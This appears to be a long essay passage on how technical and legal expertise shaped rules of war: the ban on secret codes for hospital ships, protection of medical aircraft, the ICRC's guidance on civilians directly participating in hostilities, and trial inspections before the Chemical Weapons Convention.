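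The two sides handled another difficulty much better. The Second Convention requires hospital ships not to hamper the movements of combatants, but does not specify how they should stay clear. Britain suggested a neutral zone about twenty nautical miles across on the high seas north of the islands, and Argentina accepted it without a written agreement. Hospital ships waited there and exchanged British and Argentine wounded. Junod regards this "Red Cross Box" as evidence that the law benefits from some flexibility. The parties could improvise because the Convention did not prescribe a method, whereas it flatly prohibited codes.

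The suspicion behind that prohibition was also real. In messages reproduced in a United Nations document, Argentina complained on 26 May 1982 that the *Uganda* was in a bay off the strait between the two main islands, where she was hampering combatants and sailing at her own risk. The next day it alleged that Britain was using her for military purposes. The messages do not prove the accusation, but they show how quickly an enemy may come to doubt a hospital ship. Coded radio traffic from the *Uganda* would have been unlikely to reassure Argentina.

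### How encryption became tolerable

The Falklands experience helped raise the question during work on the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (Doswald-Beck, ed., 1995). According to the ICRC, experts and senior officials from 24 countries met several times between 1987 and 1994 to draft it. Paragraph 171 proposes allowing hospital ships to use cryptographic equipment, but they must never use it to transmit intelligence or gain any other military advantage.

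The specialists acknowledged that the existing treaty did not allow this and recommended a change in the law, which only states could make. The opening paragraph of *Protected persons, medical transports and medical aircraft* (online 2010) singles out paragraph 171 as an exception to the principle that the manual does not depart from the treaties.

By then, the case for a change was stronger than in 1949. Satellite equipment increasingly came with built-in encryption, so a ship could hardly avoid having a "secret code" on board. The drafters had used possession of a code as a proxy for spying, and that proxy stopped being reliable once ordinary equipment contained one. The technology changed after the treaty was adopted, but the drafters made the effects worse by putting the technical detail in the treaty's main text, where it was hard to amend.

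The ICRC's updated commentary on the Second Convention, published in 2017, moved cautiously in the same direction. Demeyere and colleagues summarise its reasoning: encryption has become so common that it is practically unavoidable, and several military manuals have challenged the old rule. The commentary therefore finds "a certain trend in international practice" towards not treating encrypted satellite communications as a violation. More than forty reviewers, some of them naval experts, had commented on the drafts.

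Such a trend gives a ship's captain a good argument but little certainty, because neither the manual nor the commentary can amend a treaty. An enemy could still cite the English wording of Article 34. The Admiralty's worry of 1948 also remains, because a warship's crew cannot tell whether an encrypted signal contains a casualty list or a report on the warship's position. The Convention offers another safeguard, the right to control and search hospital ships, which concerns a ship's conduct rather than its equipment. But using it requires boarding the ship, which may be impossible during a battle.

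### Medical aircraft and agreed flights

The law on medical aircraft was first modeled on the law on ships and ambulances. *The Juridical Status of Medical Aircraft Under the Conventional Laws of War* describes frequent analogies with hospital ships and traces the first treaty rule to 1929. That rule protected marked aircraft while they were reserved for medical work, but barred them from flying over the firing line or enemy territory without permission. In 1949 the drafters tightened the rule by making protection depend on an agreement about each flight's height, time and route.

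To prevent abuse, Article 36 keeps medical aircraft away from enemy territory unless the parties agree otherwise, and requires them to land for inspection when ordered. Without such limits, an aircraft marked with a red cross could easily photograph enemy positions. Aircraft on genuine medical flights were also at risk, because gunners might fire before they could see the markings. The Admiralty sub-committee thought it absurd that a warship's commander should have to wait for a glimpse of the red cross before deciding whether to shoot at an approaching aircraft. It concluded that medical aircraft should have no protection except by special agreement.

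An agreement was at least conceivable for the air evacuation of the time, because most patients travelled in transport aeroplanes between airfields and an army could plan those flights in advance. But within a year or so of the conference, helicopters were picking up wounded soldiers close to the front in Korea. In Vietnam, American helicopters evacuated hundreds of thousands of patients.

A helicopter evacuation usually begins with a radio call from a unit that has just taken casualties. Its commander does not know in advance when he will need the aircraft or where it can land, and wind or enemy fire may change the route. Two armies fighting each other cannot agree on these details in the few minutes available, so crews flew without an agreement. Article 36 does not forbid such flights over friendly territory, but the crews went without the protection it was supposed to provide.

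Lack of expertise explains little of this gap. The drafters were right that markings alone would not identify an aircraft in time. They relied on flight plans agreed in advance, which suited the aeroplanes they knew but were of little use to the helicopters that soon took over medical evacuation. A far-sighted officer might have predicted this problem, since helicopters had evacuated a few casualties during the Second World War, but nobody had yet organised evacuation around them.

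### The repair of 1977

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, made the rules for medical aircraft depend on who controls the ground below. A medical aircraft flying over areas held by its own side is now protected without an agreement with the enemy. The Protocol still advises its operators to notify the enemy, especially if the aircraft will come within range of the enemy's anti-aircraft weapons.

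In the contact zone, where forward troops face each other, only an agreement between the two sides fully protects medical aircraft. An aircraft that enters without one does so at its own risk, but the enemy must respect it after recognising it as medical. Over enemy-controlled territory, protection requires an agreement. If an aircraft flies there without one by mistake or in an emergency, its crew must try to identify it, and the enemy should make reasonable efforts to have it land before attacking it.

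For a helicopter near the front, then, a great deal depends on whether the enemy recognises it. Annex I to the Protocol sets out technical means of doing this when a painted emblem is too small or too far away:

- A flashing blue light, which no other aircraft may use, signals that an aircraft is medical.
- A radio message, opening with an internationally recognised priority signal, announces the transport and gives details such as its position and route.
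- A radar transponder, a device that answers a radar's query automatically, can reply with a code reserved for medical aircraft.

The drafters expected these details to become outdated, so in Article 98 they created a shorter procedure for amending the annex. The ICRC must consult the parties within four years of the Protocol's entry into force, and afterwards at intervals of at least four years. If it considers a review necessary, it can propose a meeting of technical experts, which it must convene unless a third of the parties object within six months. A third of the parties can also require a meeting at any time.

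The experts can only propose amendments. Switzerland, which administers the treaty, calls a conference to consider them if the ICRC or a third of the parties ask for one, and a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting can adopt them. The parties then have a year to object. If fewer than a third do so, the amendment takes effect three months later for every party that has not rejected it. Silence counts as consent, so a government that has no quarrel with a new radio frequency need not steer it through parliament. (The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a comparable shortcut for its lists of chemicals.)

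The procedure has produced one set of amendments. Technical experts met in Geneva in 1990, and the amended annex, dated 30 November 1993, entered into force on 1 March 1994. It drew more heavily on standards that specialists at the international aviation, shipping and telecommunications bodies already maintained. It also recommended the blue light for protected ships and added an underwater sound signal so that submarines could identify them. The 1949 drafters had provided little besides the red cross, which a submarine captain cannot see from below the surface.

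The Protocol came into force in December 1978 and was first updated more than fifteen years later. That is slow for electronics, but the ban on secret codes has no such procedure for updates and still reads as it did in 1949.

### What the annex could not change

Article 98 covers only methods of identification. Experts meeting under it may improve a transponder signal, but they cannot remove the requirement for an agreement to fly over enemy territory, because that condition is in the body of the Protocol. They also cannot change Article 34, which belongs to a different treaty. The amended annex explicitly states that its rules do not themselves establish a right to protection.

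The annex also binds only parties to the Protocol, which the United States, for example, signed in 1977 but never ratified. Even for parties, the distinctive signals are optional, and the Protocol does not require states to report whether they use them, so it provides no count of how many do. If use at sea depends on hospital ships, few states can be using the signals there, since Demeyere and colleagues note that only a few have military hospital ships. These ships are expensive to run and hard to protect.

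The signals also work only if whoever receives them understands them. In 1995 the ICRC published a 196-page manual on the technical means of identification for hospital ships, rescue craft and medical aircraft, and crews on both sides have to know its contents. Even American fighters and helicopters over Iraq in 1994 failed to keep their identification codes matched, and two enemies will find it harder. A crew must also trust the other side to hold fire, because a blue light or a radio call helps a hostile gunner find the aircraft.

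Painted emblems have become outdated for a similar reason. The Second Convention requires hospital ships to be white with dark red crosses, which work only if an attacker comes close enough to see them. On technical advice, the Admiralty sub-committee had recommended a "somewhat revolutionary" scheme of colours and lighting in 1948, and Canada had suggested painting the ships orange. The sub-committee expected other delegations to resist such a break with tradition. The conference kept the white hull but encouraged belligerents to agree on the most modern identification methods available. Demeyere and colleagues consider that clause important now that weapons can strike from far beyond visual range.

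### An emblem for computer systems

A hospital's computers can't be marked with paint the way a hospital ship's hull can. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network may see only addresses and file names, with little to show that the machines belong to a hospital. The ICRC has explored a digital counterpart to the red cross since 2020. In May 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group to specify one.

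The charter on the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page begins with the domain name system, the directory computers use to look up names such as a hospital's web address. The holder of an emblem would publish it there, and anyone considering an operation against the holder's system could look it up and check that it was genuine, possibly without the holder noticing. That matters because a military unit is unlikely to check for an emblem if the check warns its target.

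The group has limited its first task to systems identified by a full domain name, excluding close-range methods such as QR codes and Bluetooth. It must write the requirements first, then an architecture, and then the protocol. A final round of comments on the requirements was planned for November 2025, but the group was still revising them in July 2026. According to the IETF, the requirements document was then the only draft the group had formally adopted.

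Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), from Veridigo, Brigham Young University and Packet Clearing House, wrote that draft, *Digital Emblems*. Individual engineers have offered texts for the later stages. Linker (2026) offered a possible technical core in January, in *ADEM Core Specification*, and Jensen (2026) proposed an architecture in July, in *DIEM Architecture Example*. Jensen works for the internet company Cloudflare and co-chaired the group until March.

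The people drafting this emblem know the technology well, so the usual complaint about rules for technical fields doesn't apply. They have more difficulty with the law and with the range of users they want to serve. The IETF's *DIEM Architectural Considerations* (2026) describes possible uses ranging from humanitarian protection to labels for trade and logistics. A shared design could make the emblem cheaper to adopt, but a mistake in a shipping label does far less harm than a mistake about a hospital.

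An engineering standard can provide a way to check whether a digital emblem is authentic, but states must decide who may issue one and what attackers must do when they see it. States could add the emblem to Annex I through Article 98, agree on its use between themselves, or negotiate a new treaty. Whichever they choose, the emblem will also identify hospitals to criminals who don't intend to respect it.

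## The Red Cross guidance on when civilians may be attacked

The ban on secret codes caused trouble because its wording was so definite, but the rule on attacking civilians is too vague. Soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a phrase that appears in both of the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. No treaty defines a direct part. Shooting at a patrol clearly counts and growing wheat for the army does not, but the treaties give little guidance on driving an ammunition truck or building bombs in a shed. Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC brought together military officers, government lawyers and scholars to work out what counts, and many of them then refused to be named in the resulting guidance.

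The definition of direct participation matters because it determines which civilians lose protection from attack. Michael Schmitt's *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010), a critique by one of the participants, sets out the consequences for a civilian who takes a direct part. The enemy may aim at him, may leave his death out when weighing civilian losses against the military gain from an attack, and need not take the usual precautions to spare him.

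Civilians have long worked close to the fighting. More than half of the Americans who defended Wake Island against Japan in December 1941 were contractors building a naval base. By March 2009, the American command responsible for Iraq and Afghanistan had nearly 243,000 civilians under contract, about an eighth of them in security work. The Red Cross project began with such contractors in mind, but its experts soon turned to the harder problem of irregular forces such as Hamas, Hezbollah and al-Qaeda, whose members may look like civilians.

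### Five meetings and one author

The ICRC ran the process with the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) describes five informal meetings of 40 to 50 legal experts from universities, armed forces, governments and non-governmental organisations. All attended in a private capacity, so an army lawyer's agreement would not have committed the lawyer's government.

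Melzer, a legal adviser at the ICRC, took charge of the process in 2004. He wrote the Guidance, most of the background papers and most of the reports of the meetings. Experts also contributed papers, and much of the discussion centred on one by Schmitt. According to Schmitt, the organisers had planned a document that everyone could support.

### The three tests

The Guidance consists of ten recommendations with a commentary. It centres on three tests, and an act counts as direct participation only if it passes all of them.

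The first test is a threshold of harm. The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack. It need not succeed or involve violence. Clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's telephones meets the threshold, but refusing to act as an informer does not. Cutting off a town's electricity meets it only if this also harms the military.

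Direct causation requires the act to cause the harm in "one causal step", or to be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. The second test covers modern attacks that involve many people, such as a drone strike in which one person flies the aircraft, another marks the target and a third passes on orders. All three take a direct part. Distance from the harm does not settle the question, since someone who sets a timed bomb and leaves town takes a direct part, while a cook who feeds troops at the front does not. A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun in action almost certainly takes a direct part, but one who drives it from the factory to a port does not. The enemy may still destroy the second truck, but must count its driver as a civilian when judging whether the expected loss of life is excessive.

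The last test, belligerent nexus, asks whether the act is designed to help one side in the conflict at the expense of another. It excludes most rioters and people who steal army equipment to sell it. The test concerns the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind, so a child whom an armed group forces to fight can still be a direct participant. Most of the experts accepted this, reasoning that a soldier cannot judge motives in a split second.

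A civilian loses protection from attack while preparing a specific hostile act, travelling to it, carrying it out and returning. The civilian then regains protection until the next act. Lawyers call this the "revolving door", and the usual example is a man who farms by day and fights by night.

The revolving door does not apply to a person who has a "continuous combat function" in an organised armed group, meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. The enemy may attack him at any time, as it may attack a regular soldier. Members of the same movement who only recruit, raise money, spread propaganda or smuggle weapons remain civilians. When in doubt, soldiers must presume that a person is protected.

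### A bomb in a workshop

Under the Guidance, a man who assembles roadside bombs in a workshop and stores them until fighters collect them does not take a direct part in hostilities, even if an unbroken chain of events connects his work to an explosion. Planting or detonating a bomb would be direct participation, but building one only adds to the fighters' capacity to do harm. Melzer compares this work to producing weapons in a factory. The experts agreed that workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection, but they were divided about makers of improvised bombs, according to a footnote in the Guidance.

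Working for the group for years does not make the man a fighter, because making weapons outside specific operations is not a combat function. The government can arrest and prosecute him. Its forces could also bomb the workshop, by the same reasoning as for the ammunition truck, provided they counted his likely death as a civilian loss.

Small changes in the facts would alter the result. If he builds the bomb for a particular ambush, his work may be preparation for that attack. Melzer's example is a crew loading bombs onto an aircraft for the next day's mission, which is direct participation even if nobody has chosen the target yet. If the man also goes out regularly to plant his bombs, he probably has a continuous combat function. Soldiers watching the workshop by drone could rarely tell these cases apart, and the presumption in favour of civilian status would then protect him.

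Schmitt thinks someone who makes improvised bombs is more like a lookout than a factory worker. Everyone at the meetings agreed that a lookout who reports a convoy takes a direct part in hostilities, even if he does not know which attack will use his report, because such information is useful only for a short time and in one area. Improvised bombs are similar if fighters assemble them near the battlefield and use them soon afterwards. Schmitt therefore concludes that making them is direct participation only in some circumstances. Some experts went further and would have counted everything causally connected to the attack, starting with the purchase of the parts.

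Schmitt also objects to the phrase "one causal step", which he says nobody proposed at the meetings. He imagines a civilian who reports troop movements to an intelligence centre. Analysts study the report and pass it to planners, who may wait for a better moment to attack. Several steps separate the report from the attack, but the civilian has surely taken a direct part in hostilities. The Guidance can reach the same result by treating the report as an integral part of the operation, and Schmitt allows that the phrase may just be a badly drafted explanation. This looks like an ordinary drafting fault that a line-by-line review with the experts could have removed.

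Better wording would not settle the disagreement over the workshop. If soldiers must wait until someone plants the bomb, they may never get a chance to stop it, and Schmitt notes that such bombs were causing more casualties than anything else in Iraq and Afghanistan. But if the law allows an attack on anyone who makes harm possible, it is hard to explain why the shopkeeper who sold the wire is protected. Melzer rejected "materially facilitating harm" as a test because it would expose everyone who contributes to the war effort to attack.

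### Section IX and the withdrawals

Section IX of the Guidance covers how much force soldiers may use against someone who is already a lawful target. Under its recommendation, that force "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". In one of Melzer's examples, an unarmed civilian sits in a restaurant and uses a mobile phone to direct air strikes. He is a lawful target, but if his enemies firmly control the area, they may be able to arrest him without added danger to anyone. In another, government forces may be able to capture a rebel commander who has left his weapons behind to visit relatives.

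The commentary adds that soldiers can hardly be expected to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy alive. Melzer expects the section to add almost nothing to existing rules in a large battle. It becomes important in occupied territory and other places where an army has enough control to act much as police would.

The experts remained split on Section IX. One group thought soldiers could kill such a person only if they could not capture him, and another said the law of war contained no duty to capture. In Melzer's account, the disagreement was narrower than it seems, because neither group claimed that soldiers had to accept greater risk or that they could lawfully kill when there was plainly no military need.

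A significant number of the experts, including Schmitt, asked the ICRC to delete their names after seeing the draft because they feared readers would take their names as support for the text. The ICRC published the Guidance in 2009 without a list of participants, and its president, Jakob Kellenberger, stated in the foreword that the positions were "the ICRC's alone". The yearbook article *ICRC Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) also describes a contentious process that ended without consensus.

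### The case against the Guidance

W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, attended most stages of the process before withdrawing. Adams, in *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War*, suggests that perhaps nobody has had more influence on how the United States understands the law of war. Parks attacked Section IX in a long article, using the subtitle to accuse the ICRC of lacking a mandate and expertise and of getting the law wrong. Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, summarises Parks's arguments in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2021).

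The charge about the mandate rests on the ICRC's unusual position. States gave it a role in the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but it is a private association under Swiss law, as *Governing Armed Conflicts* explains. Only states can make law, as Kellenberger's foreword acknowledged. Anyone may publish a legal opinion, so the charge is a weak objection to the Guidance as an interpretation. It is a stronger objection to the Guidance's influence, since a court is likely to give the ICRC's view more weight than a professor's.

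Parks held that a person's status or conduct is legally enough to justify an attack. In his view, if someone is a soldier or takes a direct part in hostilities, the law already presumes that killing him is militarily necessary, so an attacker does not have to prove it. An earlier draft of Section IX had apparently borrowed a test from Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, which requires that destroying a military objective offer a "definite military advantage". Parks pointed out that this test applies only to objects. The published text does not mention Article 52, and Watts thinks Parks's arguments probably led to the change.

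Parks used his considerable knowledge of ballistics and wounds to argue that Section IX would be unworkable in combat. He said troops could not move step by step from capture to lesser force to lethal force, because even high-velocity bullets often fail to stop a person. Usually only overwhelming force does so reliably, and a soldier who hesitates to use it may be killed. A lawyer without military experience could easily lack this knowledge. The argument is powerful for firefights but applies less to the man in the restaurant, whom Melzer would have soldiers capture only if they could do so without added risk.

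The layout of the Guidance may have made the misunderstanding worse. The assurance about risk, which limits the recommendation, appears only in the commentary, and an instructor is more likely to copy the recommendation itself onto a soldier's card.

Schmitt was more generous than Parks. He called the three tests a useful step forward, despite their flaws, and praised Melzer for attempting to pull together five years of argument. His main complaint was about the balance between military necessity and humanity, which he saw as the basis of the law of war. He argued that states that expect to fight will ignore an interpretation that favours humanity too heavily.

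One of Schmitt's examples compares two cooks. The enemy may attack a cook in a regular army at any time, but a cook in an armed group only while he joins in the fighting. The irregular, who had no right to fight, ends up with better protection than the soldier. Schmitt wanted to treat every member of an organised armed group as a target. He thought the presumption in favour of civilians already dealt with uncertain cases, and that attackers would seldom be able to tell which members had a combat function.

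Under the Guidance, civilians who fight on their own, and not as members of a group, regain protection once they are home. This "revolving door" troubled Schmitt because insurgents who plant bombs are often gone before the explosion, so an army's best chance may be to find their hideout and strike while they are there. He would let soldiers attack such a person until that person clearly gave up fighting, by a long absence or some definite act. If soldiers reasonably failed to notice that someone had stopped, Schmitt thought that person should bear the risk, having chosen to take part.

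The experts also disagreed about civilians who volunteer as human shields. The Guidance treats them as direct participants if they physically obstruct troops, for instance by blocking a bridge, but usually not if they stand on a building to deter an air strike. Many experts, especially those with military experience, strongly opposed this distinction. For a commander, a legal ban prevents an attack just as a physical obstacle does. Schmitt explained that these critics wanted to exclude the volunteers from the calculation of civilian losses, not to shoot them, so that an enemy could not protect a target by filling it with supporters.

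Schmitt agreed with Parks on Section IX. The law already protects an enemy who clearly shows he wants to surrender, and Schmitt called a duty to capture anyone else "purely an invention". He saw this duty as a human rights rule for peacetime policing, presented as a rule of war. In his more general essay, *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law*, he argues that states built both principles into each existing rule, so neither adds a further limit.

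### The humanitarian answer

Melzer published a reply to his critics in 2010, but he had already given a substantial defence of the revolving door in the Guidance, where he called it "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. A civilian who has fought several times may have done so under pressure and may never fight again. Soldiers who see him on an ordinary day cannot reliably know what he did last month or intends to do next. If they are allowed to attack on a guess, they will kill people who were never involved.

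This exposes a weakness in how Schmitt allocates risk. He would place the risk of error on the person who took part and then stopped, which seems fair because that person chose to take part. But soldiers can also mistake a bystander for a participant, and then the risk falls on someone who made no such choice. Schmitt would still require soldiers to check the target and hold back in serious doubt, but how well this protects the bystander depends on the quality of their intelligence.

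The two cooks also differ in ways that complicate the comparison. A regular army decides who belongs to it and puts them in uniform. Membership of an armed group may depend on family, clan or forced recruitment, and outsiders can easily mistake a relative for a fighter. A government may not prosecute an enemy army's cook for lawful acts of war, but civilians who take part in the fighting have no such immunity and may be tried for treason or murder. The ICRC guidance also lets soldiers attack organised fighters at all times, not only during an operation. Schmitt himself acknowledged that this was a major concession to the military side by those who wanted narrower limits.

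For Section IX, Melzer relied partly on the British military manual, which defines military necessity as the force required to defeat the enemy with the least expenditure of life and resources. Schmitt replied that experts who had helped write the manual disagreed with this use of it. Melzer had firmer support in a ruling by the Supreme Court of Israel, a state engaged in an armed conflict. In 2006, three years before the Guidance appeared, the court adopted much the same principle, holding that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if they can use a less harmful means. It accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous for the soldiers, and thought arrest most practical in occupied territory.

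Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, later argued for limits on killing using only the law of armed conflict, not human rights law. His argument makes it harder to dismiss the idea in Section IX as peacetime law, though it does not prove that the section was right.

### Who held the pen

Lack of expertise explains little of this dispute. Officers and government lawyers attended the meetings and plainly described specific problems they expected before the guidance was published. The footnotes show that Melzer understood most of what they said. He kept the contested passages because the ICRC, a humanitarian organisation, gave more weight to the danger of killing civilians by mistake, while his critics were more concerned about the danger to soldiers and their missions. More technical knowledge could have improved phrases such as "one causal step", but it could not have settled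 how to weigh those dangers.

How the organisers handled Section IX is less clear. Watts calls it "reportedly a late and unanticipated addition", but the footnotes in the Guidance show that participants argued over capturing or killing at the meetings of 2004, 2005, 2006 and 2008, and the report of the last meeting devotes some 26 pages to the discussion. Regular attendees therefore knew the question, although a separate section with its own recommendation may still have surprised them. Agreeing on the table of contents early would have avoided this part of the dispute.

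The experts had influence but no control over the text. They could persuade Melzer, as Parks seems to have done over Article 52, but they had no vote on the final wording and no formal right to publish a dissent within it. The footnotes report disagreements without naming anyone, and they often appeal to the "prevailing view" at meetings whose reports Melzer had mostly written himself. An expert who objected to the outcome could only withdraw his name and write an article elsewhere. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models later came from independent experts too, with the companies they consulted not holding the pen.)

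If the experts had held a veto, the guidance would probably have left out the questions they never agreed on, including Section IX, voluntary human shields and the bomb-maker. These were among the questions on which soldiers most needed an answer. The ICRC's choice produced a complete and coherent document, but without the public support of the military lawyers whose governments would have to apply it. Signed dissents printed beside the disputed recommendations might have kept more of the experts' names on the list, and would have shown readers exactly where the experts disagreed.

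### What armies and scholars have done with it

Before the Guidance, military manuals mostly left it to judgment whether a civilian was directly participating in hostilities. The British manual treated this as a question of fact, and the American naval handbook told combatants to decide honestly in each case, based on the person's behaviour, location, clothing and other information. These were open-ended duties, and the ICRC tried to make them more precise. Parks had declined to draw a bright line in a 1999 memorandum for the US Army. He thought a civilian's exposure to attack should depend largely on how important his work was to the enemy's forces.

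Watts describes "a truce of sorts" since then. Scholars who study direct participation commonly start from the Guidance, except perhaps for Section IX and parts of its account of continuous combat function. Influential military doctrine has instead relied on a good-faith judgment of how important a civilian's actions are. Watts thinks this better explains why a scout loses protection, since many steps separate his report from any casualty.

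The US Defense Department has kept its own, broader reading, which *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts with the ICRC's. The department's Law of War Manual covers acts that are an integral part of combat operations and also those that "effectively and substantially contribute" to them. A man who supplies an armed group with roadside bombs could well meet that description, so American forces might lawfully attack him under their manual while the ICRC still regarded him as a civilian.

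## Chemical weapons inspections tested before the treaty was signed

The drafters of the submarine and hospital-ship rules relied on advisers and the experience of past wars. The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva in the 1980s and early 1990s also tested draft rules in trial runs before adopting them. They sent inspectors into working chemical plants to follow the draft procedures and report what went wrong. The Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

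### Why the negotiators needed chemists

The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. To check that nobody is making them, inspectors have to enter civilian factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. One such ingredient, which West Germany chose for a trial, is also used to make antibiotics, pigments and epoxy resins.

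Companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets or interrupt production. *The Protection of Confidential Information under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) described a widely shared view that the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement had.

The draft sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds warfare agents such as sarin, which have hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 holds mainly chemicals that can be used to make such agents and that industry produces in moderate amounts. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry produces in bulk. Routine inspections of industry would concentrate on Schedule 2 plants.

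For these plants, the drafters had borrowed a method from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare the material that enters a plant with what leaves it and investigate any shortfall. Greco noted that nuclear inspectors apply this method to only three materials, uranium, plutonium and thorium, whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect. A chemical plant may make thirty products in the same vessels. Johan Molander, a Swedish diplomat, argued in December 1990 that the industry was too complex for a system based on such comparisons. His article appeared in the same bulletin as Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990), an account of the British trials.

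### Two plants in early 1989

Australia had reported on a trial inspection by June 1986, according to the archive CBW Events. In the summer of 1988 the treaty's negotiators proposed that other interested countries hold their own trial inspections. West Germany and France were among the first to do so, and their reports are in the papers of the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty.

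On 9 February 1989, five inspectors spent the day at a plant inside a large West German chemical complex. The plant made a Schedule 2 chemical for a few weeks a year and about thirty other products the rest of the time. The inspectors had visited two weeks earlier to agree on where to take samples and which papers they could read. The company let them check quantities against sales lists, storage papers and weight cards, but covered its customers' names and showed only the countries that received the goods. It also hid the reaction temperatures and pressures. All the documents stayed locked up at the plant.

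The declared quantities proved correct, and the samples contained no trace of Schedule 1 chemicals. The West Germans concluded that bookkeeping worked at a large firm, where anyone who faked one record would have to fake many others. They didn't think this held for small firms or isolated plants, so their finding only partly contradicts Molander. They also saw that the company could have made the same chemical in a part of the complex the inspectors weren't checking.

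The next month, three specialists inspected a French plant for two days. They had planned to have samples analysed on the spot, but the plant's laboratory had other work scheduled and could not have delivered results in time. They took air samples instead and learned the results only after the inspection had ended. A diplomat who writes that inspectors "may take samples" is unlikely to consider whether a laboratory will be free to analyse them.

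The French plant had secretly diverted a small amount of an intermediate chemical to test the inspectors, who found it. The French report described this diversion as fairly easy to detect and warned that inspectors might miss a systematic one concealed by a second set of accounts. The plant lost no production, but its supervisors spent the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's time on the exercise.

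Canada tested company records and quality-control procedures at a pharmaceutical site in Quebec, and Iran held a trial at a pesticide factory. By June 1991, Ross, Sams and Wright had reviewed more than forty trials for the US government in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (1991). Estimates of the work needed at the same Schedule 2 plant still ranged from three inspectors for three days to ten for five days, more than a fivefold difference in inspector-days. Ross and colleagues blamed the lack of settled procedures.

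They also pointed out that every trial had used only citizens of the host country. A real team would need interpreters and more detailed instructions. It might also face a host with something to hide, and the French admitted that the atmosphere of their trial was nothing like that of a real inspection.

### Challenge inspections at British nuclear sites

The negotiators also wanted challenge inspections, in which one country could demand to inspect any site in another at short notice, even a nuclear weapons store, and the other could not refuse. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, described how Britain tested the idea in six practice inspections.

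In the early test inspections, officials made the inspectors fight for access "inch by inch". This frustrated the inspectors, who became even more suspicious if they finally entered a building and found it empty. The British therefore devised random selective access. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, they let the inspectors choose 20 per cent of the visible bunkers to enter, so the inspectors could not learn how many weapons the station held. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, officials divided one sensitive building into about forty zones and made the same offer. They also covered objects that were too small to conceal anything relevant to chemical weapons.

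If inspectors enter a fifth of the bunkers, a single bunker of chemical shells has a four in five chance of being missed, and five such bunkers have roughly a one in three chance of all being missed. These odds are less reassuring than Cooper's view that the inspectors' free choice of bunkers practically ruled out hidden chemical weapons. A government that cheated would still be taking a serious risk, and the inspectors could ask for more access if they were not satisfied.

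The trials convinced the British government, but not everyone else. A British minister told the Conference that Britain could open any of its sites to inspectors. China wanted inspections only at "relevant" sites, and only after a political council had approved them. The United States had proposed challenge inspections in 1984 but was having second thoughts by 1990. Molander suspected that the British statement was a message to Washington.

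### Industry at Canberra

In September 1989 Australia brought chemical companies and governments together in Canberra, with 65 governments attending according to the Australian prime minister (Hawke, 1989). *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban. The major producers had previously disagreed about inspections. Australia's chief industry delegate said the world industry had never before made a joint statement "on anything".

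Industry associations also met the negotiators regularly in Geneva and submitted joint proposals on inspections in June 1991. Greco considered these meetings highly useful. But the companies did not control the text. For example, the European chemical federation wanted a proposed extra type of inspection to look only for Schedule 1 chemicals, but most Western governments thought this too narrow to be effective.

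### From the trial reports to the treaty

The British trials had the clearest influence on the treaty. Its verification annex allows "managed access" during challenge inspections and describes the techniques in almost the same words Cooper used in 1990. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose a given number or percentage of buildings to inspect.

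The treaty also has a separate annex on confidentiality, which Greco traces to a French proposal of 1989. The annex allows plans and photographs that inspectors need for only one plant to be kept locked up there, as the documents were in both 1989 trials. The draft that the West Germans were testing already contained this arrangement, and their trial confirmed that it worked.

A third change concerned the schedules. The draft selected plants for routine inspection based on which listed chemicals they made, but the West German plant could switch products within a week. Molander and others worried that a plant able to make warfare agents would escape inspection if it made nothing on the lists. Sweden proposed selecting plants by their chemical processes, and in February 1992 Australia reported a trial at a Schedule 3 or "other relevant" facility, according to a list of Conference on Disarmament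 papers.

The final treaty added a category for "other chemical production facilities". A plant site normally falls into this category if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes a year of such a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The tonnages are crude proxies for the ability to make weapons, but they brought in plants that the earlier draft had missed.

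Some of the people involved also took their experience to the new inspectorate. Ralf Trapp, a chemist and toxicologist who had advised the German delegation, published a book analysing the trials. He then spent 13 years at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, and helped to develop its procedures and train its inspectors (Trapp, 2023, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

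### Inspections since 1997

In its first five years the OPCW carried out more than 1,200 inspections in over 50 countries. By the late 2010s it was inspecting about 240 industrial sites a year. Its inspectors also verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, some 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Industry has stayed involved through a standing group of OPCW staff and industry representatives that discusses, among other things, how to make inspections more efficient (OPCW, 2018).

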